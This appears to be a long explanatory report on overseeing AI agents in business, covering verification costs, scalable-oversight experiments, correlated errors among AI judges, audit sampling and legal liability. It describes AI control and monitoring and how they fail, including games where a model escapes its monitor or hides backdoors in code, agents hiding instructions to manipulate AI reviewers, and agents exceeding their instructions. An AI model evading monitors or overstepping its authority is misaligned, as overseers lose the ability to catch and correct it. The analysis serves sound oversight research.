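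However, a firm with fewer employees may still handle more tasks, and the fixed cost depends on tasks. Imas and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure a firm's size by its people and agents together.

### Why reviewing less can pay

The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose 2% of the office's tasks go wrong, each mistake does $1,000 of damage, and a reviewer catches three-quarters of the mistakes in the work she checks. Reviewing a random task then prevents $15 of damage on average and costs $10, so it is worth doing.

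But the firm may not bear all the damage. If it loses $300 from each mistake, and suppliers, their workers or customers lose the other $700, a review saves the firm only $4.50. The firm does better by skipping it, even though everyone together does worse. Catalini and colleagues make this argument about the whole economy. They expect firms to keep the gains from unverified agents while other people bear much of the risk, and they call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is an effect on people outside a transaction). Liability rules could change this by making the firm pay for more of the damage.

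Their model follows two costs. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it depends on human time, and on how long it takes for the results to become clear. Together, the two costs divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: matching invoices to deliveries | Runaway Risk Zone: judging from documents whether a distant factory treats its staff well |
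| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a jammed machine, which then either runs or doesn't | Pure Tacit Zone: keeping the trust of a supplier over many years |

In the chair maker's business, assessing the factory falls in the Runaway Risk Zone. An agent can write a convincing assessment for a few cents, but checking it properly means sending someone there. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow because the cost to automate is falling faster than the cost to verify. They point out that the first popular AI products made short texts, images or small pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. Agents now take on longer tasks, which are harder to check.

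In the model, the economy's capacity for measurable work is the time people spend on it plus the portion of the agents' work that people can verify. For example, if a firm's agents do the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work and people can verify 30% of it, the agents add 300 hours. If the firm doubles the number of agents but people can verify only 15% of the work, the agents still add 300 hours, although the firm pays for twice as much work and appears to produce twice as much.

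The model then combines this capacity with human steering, and each makes the other more valuable. If the two have equal weight and human steering stays the same, multiplying verified work by 100 multiplies the total by 10. Unlike Amdahl's law, this part of the model sets no absolute ceiling. The bottleneck is most severe when the verifiable share falls as fast as the number of agents grows.

The model undervalues routine work if "verified" means a person has checked each item. The American office reviews only 5% of its tasks, but a correctly matched invoice is just as useful unchecked. A random sample also gives the office a fair idea of how good the rest is. The model fits the factory assessments better, because even a careful reviewer cannot tell from the documents which assessments are wrong.

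### Fewer juniors, fewer reviewers

A firm that reduces human review may find it difficult to reverse that decision if mistakes increase. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a person's capacity to steer and verify is her hours multiplied by her accumulated experience, much of which comes from routine work. When agents take over that work, fewer juniors gain the experience, and years later the firm has fewer people who can check the agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

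At the chair maker, a buyer who can spot a forged audit certificate has probably handled thousands of real ones. If agents handle all the certificates, new buyers won't learn what a real one looks like. One firm can avoid the problem by hiring experienced buyers from elsewhere, but this stops working if every firm does the same. Reviewers would then cost more. If the price of a review doubled to $20, the American office would pay $0.50 more per task, which is over half of what it saved when its agents became ten times cheaper.

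Experienced staff may speed up the automation of their own work by recording what they know. A senior buyer who writes down how she recognises forgeries helps the firm now, but she also provides training data for the system that may replace her. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse".

Some evidence suggests this process has started. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human work. Imas and colleagues report falls of 7.7% to 19% in junior employment across several studies, while senior employment held steady or grew. These figures can't show whether there will be too few experts in ten years, and firms might train people in other ways. Catalini and colleagues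 suggest practising in AI simulations, much as law students learn from mock trials.

### Will verification stay slow and expensive?

The model's gloomier predictions depend on verification remaining tied to human biology, which is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as verification only while nobody can measure it. Once software can do it, as when a program has to pass an automatic test, they reclassify it as execution. No improvement in automatic testing could therefore prove them wrong about this, because they define verification as whatever still needs a person.

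Evidence can show how much work remains in that category. Suppose the office connects its ordering system to the auditors' register, so that software can confirm every audit number. People might then need to review only 2% of tasks instead of 5%, and the cost of review would fall from $0.50 to $0.20 per task without any loss of safety.

Better tools could also make each review faster. Catalini and colleagues propose tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly. Progress may be slow, though. In a small study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a redesigned display cut the time people took to find an error by only about 15%, far less than a tenfold fall in the cost of agents.

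An executive can't read ten times as fast, but a firm can train ten reviewers if it has enough time and money. The reviewers' wages then determine the cost of review, and the number of qualified people limits how much the firm can review.

The assumption is most convincing where nobody can speed up the answer. A weakness in a new spring that laboratory tests miss may appear only after five years of use. A faster test can't settle whether a saving justifies harder conditions at a supplier, because that is a value choice. The assumption is much weaker for checking in general. Catalini and colleagues also propose agents that fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can verify their work. At the chair maker, an agent that could not confirm a factory's audit would stay with the current supplier.

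### Handing review to AI, or accepting delay

AI review would save the American office $0.44 per task, nearly all of it by replacing human reviews. The saving is real only if the AI reviewers are reliable enough. Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it checks.

A firm that accepts slower work can keep its human reviews, but this may limit how much it can do. If the office had a million tasks a year and only one qualified reviewer, it would complete 192,000 of them at $1.64 each. A rival with enough reviewers could complete all one million at $0.80 each.

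Delay often costs less than this comparison suggests, because the firm can choose what waits. When the chair maker has enough gas springs for nine weeks, an order for more can wait two days for the executive without harm. But if the assembly line has stopped for lack of a part, delaying the order might cost thousands of euros an hour. The firm can let the first kind of order wait and set clear limits within which agents may place the second kind without approval. It can also forecast earlier, so that fewer orders become urgent.

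### Does competition push people out?

A firm may want to keep its reviews but feel competitive pressure to drop them. In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Cheek, who teaches at the MIT Sloan School of Management, predicts that the firms most likely to fall behind are those that insist on a human decision where a machine could already have made it. He compares them to a driver who brakes too late when an automatic system would have stopped the car. He thinks the same applies to price changes, supply routes and customer questions, where a meeting to reach agreement delays decisions without making them safer.

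Cheek would reserve people's time for cases that need human abilities and where delegating to AI could do harm even with guardrails. He admits that agents bring a "reliability tax" at first, when people may spend longer auditing the work than they would have spent doing it. He expects the winners to get through this period and then trust their agents.

The excerpt from his book gives no data for these predictions, and braking is a favourable example because everyone agrees on what counts as success. A fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, cited by Hadfield and Koh, provides better support. In it, letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough was nearly the best possible arrangement. But fact-checking, like matching an invoice, involves no value choice.

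*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, treats the same competitive pressure as a danger. It argues that people could lose control of their future without a sudden AI takeover. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and cooperation. They need people less as AI takes over more roles, and anyone who refuses to replace people with AI risks losing ground to those who do. Losing influence in one area can also reduce it in others. For example, people with less economic power may have less influence over governments.

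At the chair maker, this might begin with the executive approving only orders above €10,000, because a rival that does the same delivers sooner. Two years later she raises the limit to €100,000. Later, the firm does not replace its last experienced buyer when he retires. Each step could be sensible given what rivals were doing, but by the end nobody at the firm could take the decisions back from the AI managers, even if the executive wanted them to.

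Firms face more pressure to cut oversight when it makes up a larger share of the price of what they sell. If each chair sells for $300 and needs one purchasing task, a rival that saves $0.40 per chair by cutting reviews gains almost nothing. The same saving matters far more to a company that sells the agents' work, such as customer support at $1 per question. The delay from reviews can matter even where their cost does not, for instance if customers choose whichever supplier answers first.

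Competition does not always stop a firm from slowing down, either. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, although its rivals were still developing new models. But this is a single case, and it followed a serious and very public failure. Small mistakes that hurt a few suppliers would put much less pressure on a firm to slow down.

To decide between these views, researchers would need to follow similar firms for several years, some of which had stopped reviewing a certain kind of decision while others continued. If Cheek is right, the firms that stopped should become more profitable than the others and remain so after mistakes that are slow to appear have been discovered. If Catalini and colleagues are right, those firms may also make more profit, but their suppliers, workers and customers should suffer more harm, so comparing profits alone would not be enough. The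 argument about gradual disempowerment would gain support if firms rarely returned decisions to humans after failures, or if those that did lost business.

Researchers would also need to know whether human review is taking less time, and whether reviewers are missing more errors as a result. Imas and colleagues recommend tracking what firms spend on staff and on AI. Those figures would be more useful alongside the hours people spend on review and the share of planted errors they catch. If review hours per task fell by 90% and people still caught the same share of errors, verification would be much less of a bottleneck than Catalini and colleagues expect. If they caught a smaller share, the drop in hours would mean that firms were checking less.

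The chair maker could run a small version of this test. It could choose twenty types of low-risk order, cut reviews from 5% to 1% for ten of them, chosen at random, and have someone examine a large sample from both groups a year later. The examiner should also contact some of the suppliers, since the firm's accounts will not show harm to others.

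## Using AI supervisors to check AI workers

Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI, but other researchers hope to make such review trustworthy by arranging it in levels. A person checks an AI supervisor, which checks agents that are too numerous or too capable for the person to check directly. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight.

The chair maker's problem is mostly that the executive has no time to read every order the hundred workers place. A supervisor agent could understand any of these orders. AI developers have a harder problem, because a new model may be more capable than any model they already trust. One proposed solution is to have a trusted model check a slightly stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still.

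### What each level has to do

A supervisor agent that checks the ordering manager's work has to recognise a bad order, even if it could not have negotiated a good one. It needs the original emails and certificates, not just the manager's summary. It has to report faults plainly, and someone has to be able to stop the order in time. The executive also needs a way to find out whether the supervisor does all this, because otherwise she is just trusting the supervisor instead of the manager.

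If three levels of supervision each check the next, and each works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 73% of the time, assuming independent failures. An extra level is therefore worth adding only if it makes the other levels' jobs much easier. Adding checkers who examine the same order avoids this problem, because a fault gets through only when all of them miss it.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

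In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure when AI supervision works. They set language models against each other in four games. In each, one model, the "Houdini", tries to get away with something, and another, the "Guard", tries to stop it.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

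where *H* and *G* are the two ratings. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini wins 9% of the time. Each model received separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model gives better answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it was able to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and then level off once more ability stopped helping.

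| Game | Houdini | Guard | Effect of more general ability | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | A secret killer among villagers | The villagers, who vote on whom to remove | Helps both, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters who defend opposite answers | A judge who picks the right answer | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful flaw in a working program | Decides whether the program has one | Helps both, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
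| Wargames | Plays an AI that tries to escape its developer | Plays the AI's monitor | Helps the Guard, hardly the Houdini | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so the result there is worse than it looks. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis were better at writing flawed programs that still worked, but no better at hiding the flaw.

The percentages in the last column already assume the best number of levels. Engels and colleagues calculated that number by splitting the gap into equal steps. In the simplest case, one more point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If *D* is the whole gap and *A* is how far a Guard outrates a Houdini of the same general ability, the chance that all *n* levels succeed is

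[1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

Several levels of oversight work better than one only when the task favours the overseer, called the Guard. Suppose the gap is 800 points. If the task favours the Guard by 400 points, one level succeeds 9% of the time, two levels 25% and four levels 33%, but ten levels only 23%, because there are so many ways to fail. If the task favours neither side, one level succeeds 1% of the time and four levels 0.3%.

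An executive can use this when she decides what agents must submit. For example, she could require a valid audit number for a factory, which is easy to check and hard to fake. If agents instead submit a well-written argument that the factory treats its staff decently, adding supervisors to read it might not help, because such an argument is hard to check and easy to fake.

These success rates are rough. The models' general ratings covered a range of only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. Engels and colleagues ran only single-level games and calculated the multi-level results. They also told the Houdinis to misbehave, and a model with its own reasons to misbehave may act differently. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The general finding, that success depends on which side the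 task favours, relies less on the particular models tested.

Two papers from 2026 discuss the result without repeating the games. Azevedo points out that the result comes with no theory of how to allocate oversight, and offers one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a different method, with formal guarantees, for overseeing agents while they work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says it is too early to rank debate against other methods for agents in real use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield say in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

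However, informal AI review is already common. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have no choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read the first copy's output.

### Checkers that miss the same faults

A second copy of an AI checker may add very little, because it may miss the same faults as the first. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same faults.

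Real checkers fall between these extremes, and the correlation between their errors measures where. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checkers always err on the same items. If each checker misses a share *q* of the faults and the correlation is *ρ*, the share that both miss is *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly AI judges' errors are correlated. The study asked language models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted ones. Ten judges built on small, openly available models had an average error correlation of 0.21. The average was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. These three were right about 92% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

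The table applies those correlations to 1,000 faulty orders and two checkers that each miss 10% of them. The correlations might be higher or lower in purchasing, because checking orders is a different task from choosing between two answers.

| Correlation | Faulty orders that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.21 (the ten small judges) | 29 |
| 0.56 (the three leading models) | 60 |
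| 1 (identical errors) | 100 |

Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a group of *n* judges is equivalent to, using the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). The ten small judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models to 1.4. So when three supervisors agree, an executive should be only a little more confident than if she had asked one.

Earlier studies found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. In another set of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In both sets, more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

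An AI supervisor's own mistakes affect how it grades other models' work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

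Buying the supervisor from another company is a weak remedy, because leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same one in Hossain and colleagues' tests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. The problem may be worse in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although those are older models and some of the outcomes may have been in their training data.

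Pairing a leading model with a weaker one gives more independence, with an error correlation of only 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' tests. But the weaker models were wrong so often that a majority vote of eleven judges of mixed strength was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A weaker checker may be more useful if its disagreement sends an order to a person than if it has a vote.

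Giving an AI supervisor different evidence from the worker's can help more than giving it a different model. If a worker accepts a forged certificate, a supervisor that rereads the certificate may be fooled too, but one that checks the auditor's own register will find that the certificate's number isn't there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that at least one agent in every chain check against an independent source.

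The firm can also measure how often its AI supervisors miss the same errors. Suppose it plants 200 errors, and two supervisors miss 20 each. If their misses were independent, about 2 errors would get past both. If 12 do, the second supervisor catches only 8 of the 20 errors the first missed, instead of about 18.

### What sampling by people adds

The executive can also have people check a random sample of the orders that the AI supervisors have passed. If a share *f* of tasks is faulty, *m* random checks find at least one fault with probability

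1 − (1 − f)^m

With a fault rate of 1%, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. The table shows how the checking work grows as faults become rarer, for a department that handles 50,000 orders a year and takes ten minutes per check.

| Fault rate | Faulty orders per year | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 30 | 5 |
| 1% | 500 | 300 | 50 |
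| 0.1% | 50 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 30,000 | 5,000 |

These numbers are correct only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. At a fault rate of 1%, reviewers who recognise three-quarters of the faults they see need about 400 checks instead of 300.

Sampling works well for common faults because finding one can prevent many more. On average, 300 checks include only three of the 500 faulty orders in the second row. But if one of those three shows that agents accept expired certificates, a new rule in the ordering software can stop all later orders with the same fault.

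Random sampling is less reliable for catching rare, severe faults. Suppose that five orders a year send €1 million each to a fraudulent supplier. A sample of 300 orders has a 3% chance of including one, and by the time a reviewer finds it the money may be gone. Even if all 300 checks find no fault, the true fault rate could still be almost 1%. The formula also only works if the fault rate is steady, but copies of one agent may all start making the same mistake on the same day.

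To find rare faults, people need to check the work most likely to contain them. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar calculation for audits of AI research. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. When failure rates are low, they want auditors to rely on signs of risk. The chair maker could flag first orders from new suppliers, changed bank details and cases where two supervisors disagree. If 500 flagged orders contained four of the five frauds, checking all 500 before payment could stop them. Checking 500 random orders would catch one fraud about every twenty years.

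A good supervisor is also harder to check by random sampling. If 2% of the workers' orders are faulty, a person needs to check about 150 for a 95% chance of finding a fault. If the supervisor removes nine-tenths of those faults, the person needs to check about 1,500. She could learn much sooner how many faults the supervisor misses by planting errors, as Reid and colleagues recommend for testing human reviewers.

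### Passing proof up the chain

People can check samples only if they can trace who did what. Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to do this when agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. A may have no access to C, so B checks C's work and signs a report on it with a cryptographic key. B then sends A its own result and the signed report. A checks B's work and uses the report to check that B verified C's work properly. Longer chains repeat this at every link.

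The signature shows which agent vouched for the work and that nobody has changed the report since, but not that the report is true. If B and C both accept a forged certificate, A receives a false claim with a valid signature. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an outside party certify B's checking process. A would then also rely on that party's judgement.

They describe four ways to verify a result:

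- **Direct inspection.** A checks the result itself, for example by running tests on a piece of code.
- **A third party.** An expert or a specialised auditing agent checks it.
- **Cryptographic proof.** A supplier could prove that every wage in a payroll file is above the legal minimum without revealing the wages. The proof would not show that the file is genuine.
- **Consensus.** Several agents judge the result, and those that side with the majority earn a reward.

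Shared errors damage consensus most, because agents that make the same mistake would form the majority and collect the reward. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a dishonest agent could hide instructions in its work to manipulate the AI reviewers. A trick that works on one reviewer may work on every reviewer that runs on a similar model.

Somebody also has to keep the separate checks consistent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. At the chair maker, that would be the firm itself or a company it pays.

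### What is left for the person at the end

The executive still decides what counts as a fault. If her rules don't mention late payment, three levels of supervisors working from those rules may all approve it. Tomašev and colleagues want organisations to decide which results AI may verify and which people must evaluate directly. They also want approval screens to be quick for routine work but to require a justification when a case is uncertain or critical.

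When an AI supervisor reports to the executive, she should give more weight to the checks its report has passed than to how convincing it sounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol in which a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. It cites experiments in which judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposite answers than when the judges questioned a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. For a large and disputed order, the executive could therefore have one agent argue for it and another against it, then check the original documents on the points where they disagree.

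She also has to understand the system well enough to do this. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research. Those people may use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. Between them, they have to explain how the work was designed, what it does and why they made the main choices. If they can't, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they can.

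The chair maker could have an outsider question the executive and her staff in the same way, asking which records each AI supervisor reads, which faults it missed in the last test, and who can overrule it. If nobody knows, people should go back to reviewing those orders until somebody does.

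## Who answers for what the agents do

One of the chair maker's worker agents tells a small supplier, "We expect to order from you every year." The supplier spends €60,000 on a machine to meet those orders, and a month later the agents switch to a cheaper firm. The supplier can't recover its money from the agent, which owns nothing and is not a legal person, so it has to pursue whoever used the agent. A firm can hand over almost any task to agents, but by law it stays responsible for the results, which limits how far it can delegate.

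Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case alongside an American one, in which a court allowed a claim that Workday, a company whose AI screens job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. The company that supplies the AI may therefore be liable as well as the firm that uses it.

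The chair maker might argue that nobody could have foreseen the email. This is a defence in most legal systems, but Blycha and colleagues think it is a weak one for AI agents. In the cases they cite, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens, and published incidents have shown that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. A firm that took sensible precautions might still win, since negligence also depends on how much care was reasonable.

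A pending lawsuit concerns how much care AI developers owe. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents that include the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were misleading.

### What a board can delegate

An AI agent can't be a company director either. Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. Britain's Companies Act 2006 lets one company serve as a director of another, but an AI agent is not a company, and every company must still have at least one human director.

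Delegation can go a long way below the board, and Australia's Corporations Act is unusually explicit about the consequences. Directors may delegate any of their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or any other person, unless the company's constitution forbids it. They are responsible for what the delegate does as if they had done it themselves. A director avoids this responsibility only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the delegate was reliable and competent and would respect directors' duties.

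Since the Act assumes that the delegate is a person, the chair maker's board would probably have to delegate to the executive, who uses the agents as tools. She would still need grounds for relying on them, and results from tests with planted errors would be much better evidence than a year of reassuring summaries.

Courts have also limited how far directors can rely on reports. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian court ruled against directors who had approved accounts listing about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers had prepared the accounts and an outside auditor had checked them, but the directors still had to read and understand them. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee or regular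 process for food safety. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting on the risks most central to the business, though shareholders rarely win such cases.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more specific about what boards should do. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor to check it again, and appoint an independent committee of the board. The committee oversees the controls, receives the internal and external reports, and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

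The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it adds no regulatory requirements. It doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord covers only companies that develop or deploy the most advanced models, so it probably requires nothing of the chair maker's board.

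The accord might still matter in court. If a company advertised its board committee and then ignored the committee's reports, a state could accuse the company of misleading the public, as California has accused OpenAI. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

### Decisions that the law reserves for people

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only of systems it classes as high-risk. According to INNOQ's *Article 14*, an unofficial copy of the text, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The firm that uses the system has a separate duty to choose overseers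 with competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

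Even then, ordinary purchasing will mostly fall outside Article 14. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate staff or allocate work according to people's behaviour. A manager agent that gave jobs to human buyers according to how quickly they worked might therefore be high-risk, but it would not be if all its workers were software.

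Where Article 14 does apply, the speed of agents' decisions makes it hard to satisfy. An executive with half a minute for each of 1,000 daily decisions can't properly monitor them. *Regulating AI Agents* finds the Act's approach poorly suited to systems that firms want because they run largely without people. The Act is also designed for systems whose risks stay fairly stable after release, whereas agents adapt as they work. However, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. A firm might meet it with automatic limits, alarms and a working stop button, provided the overseer has time to respond.

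On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the system's data or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. The employer can't use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also notify the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

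The employer also carries the burden of proof once someone shows that it used an automated system for the decision. It must then show that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the system. But the law does not define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes. A reviewer who uses the same data as the system may also miss its errors. If a faulty log understates how many orders a buyer handled, both may reach the same wrong conclusion.

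The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes three hours at $60 an hour, it costs $180, so the penalty alone makes review worthwhile only if the employer expects the authorities to punish more than 36% of violations. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping the review riskier.

The law is also narrow. A bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors too, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. If the chair maker's American office were in California, its agents could still drop a self-employed supplier without anyone reviewing the decision. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes another new law, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

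### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a human decision-maker can harm the person who fills that role. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest operator takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

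One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Accounts of the crash focused on their mistakes. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them just when the speed sensors had failed.

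Blame can fall mostly on one person who is only partly at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for automated driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators criticised how it supervised its drivers and how little it did to stop them becoming complacent while watching a machine that usually worked.

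The purchasing executive would be in a similar position if the chair maker named her as responsible for all hundred agents and changed nothing else. She would probably see a bad order only in a manager agent's summary. The log would show her approval, and the firm could point to it as proof of human oversight. The log probably wouldn't show who chose the model, set the number of orders or refused to pay for another reviewer.

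That doesn't excuse her from everything. If she had time to stop the payment but ignored an alarm about a forged certificate, she deserves much of the blame. A fair inquiry would ask what she could have known, how long she had to act, and what she had the power to change.

### Comparing the remedies

Naming a responsible person, as Wiles and colleagues suggest, at least gives suppliers and staff someone to contact, and gives that person a reason to look closely. Naming her works only if she also has the power to stop the agents, limit their orders and see the original emails. She should make her requests in writing, so that if she asks for a second reviewer in March and the finance director refuses, there is a record of who accepted the risk.

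Making the firm liable puts the cost of mistakes on the people who can pay for more reviewers or slow the agents down. At the American office, a $10 review cost the firm more than it saved, because outsiders bore $700 of the $1,000 cost of each mistake. The table shows how liability would change that.

| Rule | What the firm expects to pay per mistake | What one review saves the firm |
|---|---|---|
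| The firm bears only its own losses | $300 | $4.50 |
| The firm is liable for all harm, but victims trace half the mistakes to it | $650 | $9.75 |
| The firm is liable for all harm, and victims trace every mistake | $1,000 | $15.00 |

Full liability makes review worthwhile, but not if half the victims can't find out whose agent harmed them. That is a real risk, because different companies may have built the model, turned it into an agent and put it to work. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this the many-hands problem and argues that requiring developers to disclose information doesn't solve it.

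Strict liability would make the firm pay even if it had taken reasonable care, so victims wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a chain of agents. Blycha and colleagues warn that it could discourage firms from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Firms might then give up beneficial agents as well as those that do more harm than good.

Liability also fails when the firm can't pay. If agents cause €50 million of harm and the firm has €5 million, most of the harm goes uncompensated. Compulsory insurance, which most countries already require for cars, would cover much of the shortfall. But if the premium is the same however much the firm reviews, a review again saves it only $4.50. To give the firm more reason to review, insurers would have to lower premiums as its checking improved.

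Insurers would also struggle to set premiums. Anthropic's shopkeeping agents improved greatly in the company's own offices, but *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a PlayStation. Identical agents can also fail together. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a €1 million claim in a given year, an insurer covering them all can expect about €10 million in claims. If all the firms use the same model and the claims have the same cause, the insurer could instead face a 1% chance of owing €1 billion.

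Machine-enforced limits are meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. In November 2026 Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry would link every agent to one or more identified people or companies. Each agent would carry a "smart legal instrument", a set of legal terms in a form software can read, and software would check the agent's actions against those terms and the law in force when it acts. The responsible party could also revoke the agent's authority.

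Such a system would handle some of the chair maker's problems much better than others. EU law generally limits the payment period in contracts between businesses to 60 days, unless the parties expressly agree to a longer one that is not "grossly unfair" to the supplier. Software can count the days reliably, but judging unfairness is harder. If an AI model makes that judgement, the firm is again relying on AI to check AI. The email about ordering every year raises the same difficulty, since the software would have to recognise a friendly sentence as a promise.

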